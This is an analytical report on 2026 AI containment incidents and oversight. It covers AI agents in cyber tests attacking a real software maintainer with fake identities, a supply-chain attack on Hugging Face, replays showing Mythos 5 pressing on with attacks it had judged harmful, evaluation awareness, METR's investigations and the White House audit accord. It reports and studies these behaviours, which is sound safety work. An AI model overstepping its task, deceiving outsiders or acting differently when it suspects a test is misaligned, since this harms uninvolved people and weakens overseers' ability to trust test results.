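AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already alerted GitHub, which helped to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, which was slow for a warning that might have helped OpenAI check its other tests, but much faster than the months that passed before Anthropic found its incidents. Inside AI Policy notes that AISI also released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. Outsiders could therefore judge what the agents had been told.

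AISI then searched its old records for similar cases. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing almost four million messages by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI also promised three changes to its testing. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Live monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions. AISI also reconsidered its test design and is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made the three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of the testing it had paused.

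### Realism and containment

Critics argued that AISI should have foreseen this. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, introduced the news with "It happened again" (Willison, 2026). Others said online that letting these models onto the open internet was obviously wrong, especially after the attack on Hugging Face.

When AISI started its test on 25 July, it had good reason to expect that an agent with a hard task and an open connection would use the connection to get around the task. Four days earlier, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. AISI could not have predicted the fake identities or the pressure on a maintainer.

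A second group of critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that there is nothing "rogue" about a model hacking real systems after being told to hack. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, took a middle position in Inside AI Policy. He thought the actions were "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but broke no explicit prohibition, and compared the models to genies that grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. The comparison fits the supply-chain attack well, but less so the seven runs on the forbidden network, where the prompt did contain a prohibition.

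Schneier also defended the testing itself, arguing that criminals will use these models whether or not anyone has tested them. AISI similarly argues for realistic tests, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools, and a test without the internet may underestimate what a model can do. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

This is a good argument for giving agents information and tools, but a much weaker one for letting them send messages to strangers or change other people's software. A tester can provide information and tools without allowing those actions, for example through copies of software libraries or a list of approved sites, as the US government's testers do. According to OpenAI, the task in AISI's test did not require the out-of-scope actions, so the test would have lost little if they had been blocked.

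The choice is harder when the tester wants to measure the dangerous skill itself. Real attackers do deceive maintainers, and a test that rules this out can't measure how well a model would do it. But the maintainer in July had not agreed to take part, and making a test realistic doesn't justify that. The alternative is to simulate the people and the websites as well. AISI did this in its follow-up research, but some of the models could detect the simulation.

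### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour, having shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), first examines whether the model attacked the maintainer because it sincerely believed that person was simulated.

In a long run, an agent eventually produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. For the experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took one such summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for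 up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its commands. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this substantially, to 3 of 25 runs.

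This is hard to explain as an honest mistake. It is consistent with Anthropic's reruns of the earlier PyPI incident, in which better evidence that the target was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", much like the biased reasoning Anthropic had described. They list 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human developers keep such files. Another treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an invented world, although it was 2026. All the bad arguments they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would presumably produce some errors in the other direction.

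Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

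The replays also began at an unfavourable point, after the attack had been prepared. XenoSpectrum reports that in the October analyses, early recognition of harm made attacks less frequent, but Mythos 5 almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. A model may therefore behave quite differently at the start of an attack than in the middle of one.

### Did newer models improve?

To study the start of an attack, AISI built 100 simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available. A second model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers, websites and people. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For runs in which it did not try, the last column gives the main reason stated in the model's reasoning.

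| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
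| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since the model mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model that decided on the same basis would attack more often. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early, when the model had used up its context (the amount of text it can take in at once).

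According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to its models' improvement. AISI does not rule this out. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and a model that knows this may behave well for that reason alone.

### Why evaluation awareness undermines a test

A test of ability can still be useful when a model has some awareness that it is being evaluated, because the model still has to find the flag. It may hold back on purpose, but it can't show a skill it lacks. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, explains that such a test must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of what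 it will do elsewhere.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model can have, which bias test results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may act better than usual, so the test underestimates the danger. If it merely thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may act worse than usual because it believes nobody can be harmed, and the test may then overestimate the danger.

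Researchers measure both in two main ways. They can search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, which misses any suspicion the model does not write down. They can also ask the model afterwards what it thinks the test was for, but the question may give it the idea. The two methods can produce very different results. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour, but when asked afterwards, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. Its true level of awareness during the runs was probably between the two.

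The other kind of suspicion was most common in GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and every other model in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra was often right, and Souly and colleagues confirmed some of the simulation errors it reported, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model also reported errors that did not exist, in one case because it had miscounted the characters in a file's fingerprint.

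This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, since the model may have carried out some of its attacks only because it recognised the simulation. Souly and colleagues accept this but remain concerned. The July incidents support their concern, because the models that attacked real organisations had also described them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI detected signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said that nothing is real.

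### How much could awareness explain?

A rough calculation shows how often the Claude models would have to suspect a test for that to explain their improvement. If a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks in a share *r* of the other runs, its measured attack rate is (1 − *a*)*r*, where *a* is the share of runs in which it suspects a test. For a model as prone to attack as Mythos 5, *r* is about 0.6. To bring the measured rate down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, *a* would have to be over 99%. Opus 5's 1% would require about 98%.

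Awareness can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the newer models suspected a test in almost every run and suspicion always stopped them from attacking. That seems unlikely but possible, since models don't write down every suspicion. A mixture of training and awareness is more plausible. For example, if Mythos 5.1 had suspected a test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the others would be about 3%, far below 60%.

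Anthropic's experiment with impossible training tasks is separate evidence that training matters, but it did not produce Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show how much of their improvement came from training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Mythos 5.1 almost never started an attack in the 100 scenarios, but in the replays it often continued the one it inherited from Mythos 5's summary. GPT-5.5 did the same, despite a perfect score in the scenarios. Whatever made these models safer at the start of a task did not reliably make them stop an attack already under way. Opus 5.5 did stop, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

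More realistic simulations would help separate the two explanations, and AISI is working on them. For the GPT-6 Astra test, its researchers gave the simulating model tools for calculations it had been getting wrong, and let it repair mistakes that the tested model had noticed. But each new model may notice more mistakes. A live internet connection would eliminate most of them, but it would also put outsiders at risk again. AISI (2026) now holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so it will have to accept some loss of realism.

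Both October analyses came from organisations with a stake in the answer, since AISI built the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

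## METR's outside investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI and has agreed to examine Anthropic's incidents. It does this work by invitation and cannot demand documents or interviews. AISI is also sending METR its transcripts. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it is less independent of AISI, which it lists as a funder.

### Six days at OpenAI

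On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, METR published an outline of the access outside researchers would need to investigate such an incident, according to METR's *Updates*. Three investigators arrived at OpenAI the next evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

The investigators had planned to stay two days. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two days in early August, and they ran more experiments. When they then pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a broader set of transcripts. They had at first taken a word that kept appearing on the agents' message board for a phase of a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name,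 usually that of the agent that organised much of the work.

By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning. To read every transcript in the six days, each investigator would have had to read more than 70 very long ones a day. They left most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR took no fee and could have afforded the credits, which came to less than 1% of the commitments it had raised in the previous six months. It depended more seriously on the transcripts, because it could not have bought them anywhere.

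OpenAI also limited METR to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. This scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for repair. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so METR could add little about the warnings OpenAI had missed before then. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI to learn what its staff did, although METR provided an outside account of the agents' actions.

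### What a redaction statement covers

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

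When a company redacts material, METR first tries to agree with it on wording that describes what is missing, so that readers can see where a conclusion rests on hidden evidence. METR then puts a redaction summary statement at the top of the report to indicate whether anything important remains undescribed. According to the statement for this investigation, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement covering all four companies.

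This statement is useful because a company can no longer remove the key evidence without readers finding out. But readers must trust METR's judgement of what was important, and the statement doesn't cover material the company never handed over or questions it placed out of scope.

It also doesn't cover changes of tone. OpenAI commented on the draft in addition to redacting it, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies. It was "consciously aware" that its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

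The admission is unusually candid, and the concern is reasonable. A company that invites investigators in and gets a damning report may end up worse off than one that keeps quiet, and other companies will notice. But readers can't tell which sentences METR softened, and an investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to soften its report.

### Anthropic's incidents and its risk report

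Anthropic announced on 31 August that it was planning an independent review by METR of the break-ins during its cyber tests and of the AISI incident. By 9 September it had signed an eight-week agreement, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, has no report on these incidents. This is only weak evidence that no report exists, because the list also leaves out METR's investigation at OpenAI.

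Anthropic's staff found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, before the review had properly begun. Preparing for an outside review can evidently expose mistakes that a company's internal search has missed, whatever the reviewer later finds.

METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. For these reviews, Anthropic assembles the evidence and METR criticises the argument, whereas at OpenAI METR worked from the raw records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic,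 METR made minor changes to the wording and method but changed none of its conclusions.

A veto is a much stronger power than redaction because it can leave no sign that a report was written, whereas a redacted report is still published with a visible gap. The uncut publication of this review is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would have treated an unfavourable one. Any set of reviews published under a veto may be missing the most unfavourable ones.

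METR handled company feedback more openly in May. It published two versions of its review of the February risk report, the second of which accounts for changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). Each version has an appendix explaining how the two differ, so readers can judge the changes themselves.

### Access like an employee's

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Under the proposal, as Gyges quotes it, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its competitors followed, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place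 inside banks.

Comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor belongs to a public authority that can order changes, while an embedded evaluator can only report. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff to do the job.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's tasks include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. In principle, this access would let them examine the company's test environments. An evaluator with this access in early 2026 could have asked whether Anthropic's cyber tests were really offline.

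On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The review that was subject to a veto appeared five days after the announcement, but it was done under an earlier agreement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early discussions with several other groups, including Hugging Face.

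Anthropic argues that it should embed evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information could help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can examine this material privately and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The arrangement works only if the evaluators are free to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

### The fight over what evaluators may publish

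Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were privately asking for considerably more control. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take trade secrets to a rival.

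One proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either might reduce leaks, but employees may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company has a harder time judging whether its practices are normal. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four developers within a month, and under such a ban it would have needed a separate team for each.

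The companies have some reason to worry about outsiders' security. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and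 that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

Anthropic's exception for newcomers apparently gives the most freedom to evaluators the company already knows, and the least to those who might bring a fresh view. If the exception applies to Accenture, which Anthropic appointed only in September, Anthropic both pays the evaluator and approves its reports.

Better contracts will not settle every dispute. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers vital intellectual property. METR's next reports on Anthropic covered a subject where the two overlap almost completely.

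### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

If AI models help to build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

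METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The central estimate was below two, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR and Anthropic also differed on whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger, so a company should probably count a borderline case as a crossing.

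METR had much broader access when forming this view than it had for the October review of the misalignment section. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

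On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of the situation in October. Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In METR's main analysis, an index built from many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave those estimates little weight because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

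Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. In a passage quoted by Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

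Anthropic's stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic also stands to gain from the secrecy, and nobody without a stake decided which details were too dangerous to publish.

The terms of METR's engagements varied widely within a few months, even at the same company.

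| Engagement | Access | Payment | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Six days on the premises; about 1,300 transcripts | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Seven questions about 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI could remove non-public information | 26 August |
| Anthropic: misalignment section of the risk report | The internal report only | No fee | One section | Anthropic could remove anything, but removed nothing | 20 October; Anthropic had a veto |
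| Anthropic: speed of AI research | Private report, internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | No fee | One section of the risk report and a broader assessment | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | 5 November |
| Anthropic: embedded team | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No fee | Risk assessments | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive findings | Anthropic has no veto |

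The review with the weakest formal protection was published without redactions, while the one with much better access had most of its best evidence redacted. This is probably because the first drew on a single document and the second on some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets. For the same reason, OpenAI's lighter redactions do not show that it is more open than Anthropic. METR was investigating a past attack at OpenAI, and the company had already decided to publish its own account of it.

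### Reports from people nobody invited

Most people who find a fault in an AI system have no agreement with its developer. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) presents a proposal for them, drawn up with experts from universities, the AI industry, security and civil society. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, estimates that about a billion people use these systems. No company's testers speak all of their languages fluently or know every profession in which they use the systems. Longpre distinguishes between a company's own testers, "second-party" evaluators such as AISI, and independent third parties, who could be anyone from a doctor to a journalist. METR's invited work would presumably count as second-party evaluation.

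Outsiders who find a conventional software security flaw can report it through an established platform, often have legal protection if they follow the rules, and may receive a reward. Google alone paid out $12 million in rewards in a year. For most AI flaws that aren't conventional security flaws, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, Longpre found no legal protection, proper reporting system or real rewards. People who found such a flaw therefore tended to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media.

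The proposal has three main parts:

- **A standard report form.** It would collect the details that a developer needs to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is.
- **Coordinated disclosure.** A coordinator would pass the report to everyone who can help. A prompt that defeats several companies' models would go to all of them, and a report of corrupted training data would also go to the data's suppliers.
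- **Legal protection and rewards.** Researchers who test in good faith would have a safe harbour, meaning a promise that following the rules will not expose them to legal action, and could earn money for what they find.

A coordinator might have helped in July 2026. After Hugging Face shut out the agents, OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own. A coordinator could have shortened that delay by asking every large developer about the agents, provided that each searched its records promptly. It could also help with faulty tests. For example, an outside auditor reported unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but got no reply.

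Adoption had only just begun when Longpre gave this account in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced their first bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and Longpre's group was planning to build the reporting system. The voluntary practices that US agencies published in October 2026 share part of that system's aim, because they call for developers to coordinate with affected parties after an incident. But they leave it to the developer to start that process, while Longpre wanted outsiders to be able to do so.

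Even a complete system of this kind would miss most failures inside developers' tests. Outsiders can examine a released model, but they can't see a private test's network rules or transcripts. They learn of a containment failure only if it reaches them and they recognise it. Hugging Face recognised the one that reached it, but the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact about its break-ins had not recognised theirs.

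## The White House accord and its voluntary audits

METR could investigate at OpenAI and Anthropic only because each company invited it. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised President Donald Trump that they would bring in outside assessors. Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump also signed, on the same day that a bill on outside testing failed to advance in the Senate.

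Trump published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. An executive order signed the same day replaces the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Four layers of control

Under the accord, the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this promise to the incidents Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed over the summer.

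The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed. The third is outside assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and outside assessors.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the most detailed account of the outside assessment. Each company must partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

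That wording sets a fairly low standard, because it measures a company's controls against the company's own intentions. It would have covered the open connection in Irregular's tests, which Anthropic had intended to be offline. It less clearly covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not applied its monitors to its cyber evaluations or meant to, so the monitors didn't fail to operate as intended. An auditor could still object that OpenAI lacked the controls it needed to stop its models from hacking, but the auditor would then be judging whether the controls are adequate as well as whether they work.

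It is also unclear how far the audits extend to evaluation environments. The first layer covers training and deployment, but most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. The promise about hacking seems broad enough to include tests, but a company could give its auditor a narrower scope. Contractors such as Irregular did not sign the accord, so an auditor would see their environments only if the developer arranged it.

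Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description. A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it, and nobody has the authority to rule that a company has violated it.

Existing law still applies. Duball mentions a class action alleging that OpenAI breached California's computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can in principle pursue companies that deceive the public about what they do, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Neither private lawsuits nor FTC enforcement lets anyone order an audit before something goes wrong.

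### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The accord had no dates. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to lead the administration's work on AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

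The White House published a first set of deadlines on 3 December, after the task force met with the companies. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which names Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Layer of the accord | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
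| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assessment | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the only deadline for outside assessment by signing a contract on 31 December. METR's review of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. An audit of the same length that began on 31 December would end in mid-March, well after the board committee's first meeting.

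The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the auditor to check. This may be sensible, since an experienced auditor could point out gaps while a company is still drafting its standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be assessing some of their own work.

Still, the deadlines are an improvement on the September text, because journalists can ask in January about what had been an open-ended promise. Outsiders may have to rely on companies for answers, because the roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has agreed to announce.

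### Who audits, and against what

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and customers could not easily tell the difference.

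Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm also helped design the controls, readers have reason to doubt its objectivity. If the scope left out the main risks, readers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

Desai's firm stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, as Fortune discloses at the top of the article. This matters for her proposed remedy but not for her complaint, which anyone can check against the terms of the accord. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept independent review of their quality. These requirements would be sensible whoever proposed them. She also recommends accreditation "where appropriate", which could favour established assurance firms over small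 research groups.

That would be a poor trade if it excluded the people best able to find the faults. The cases in 2026 involved impossible tasks, network rules and what agents wrote in very long transcripts. An accountant's training does not cover much of this, and Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals can automatically assess every part of an AI system. In one recent attempt to combine the two, the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC pair a standard examination of a firm's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents. AIUC's certification repeats those tests every quarter.

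The companies choose their own auditors and apparently pay them. In September, according to webindia123, they promised to "partner with" an assessor, but the December list says "hire". Taken literally, "hire" fits Accenture, which Anthropic already pays, better than METR, which takes no fees from AI companies. The evaluator less independent of Anthropic may therefore be the more obvious choice for meeting the deadline.

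There is also no common standard. Each company will have its own minimum internal standards, so six companies could adopt six different sets. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to formulate shared safety standards and best practices, so the differences may narrow. Until then, the audits will not be lab-neutral. Favourable audits at Meta and Google would show that each company follows its own rules, but not which company is safer.

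Publication is perhaps the largest gap. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and neither the reported terms of the accord nor the December list requires the company to show them to anyone else. The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but people outside the company can't draw much confidence from reports they never see. Amodei had promised earlier in September that Anthropic's embedded evaluators could publish their key findings, but the accord does not extend that promise to the other five companies.

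### Why the administration prefers commitments

On the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

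Duball reports that Trump gave reporters several reasons, including that AI models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". METR's difficulties at OpenAI partly support this. But the accord depends on outsiders being able to do this work. If models are too complex for a government inspector, they are probably too complex for a hired auditor with the same access.

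Trump also praised the "tremendous self-policing" already taking place. Anthropic's conduct partly supports this, since the company searched its records and published unflattering findings without a legal order. However, it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" people who misuse AI. This is a reasonable response to criminals who use a model to attack someone. It helps less when a developer's own agent gets out of a badly configured test, because nobody intended the attack and the damage is done before an investigator arrives.

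The better argument for voluntary commitments is that the technology changes faster than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House AI task force report, and called consensus "elusive". Companies can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, though the revision may weaken it.

Several of those involved described the accord as provisional. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Amodei said after the meeting that ways of addressing the risks were still under discussion. But Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

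The promise to empower an internal team looks more useful in light of a New York Times story from the same day. According to Duball's summary, the story reported that concerns among OpenAI staff about the security of its models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team might have acted on such concerns, but only if it had the authority to stop a test.

### The Paris Call

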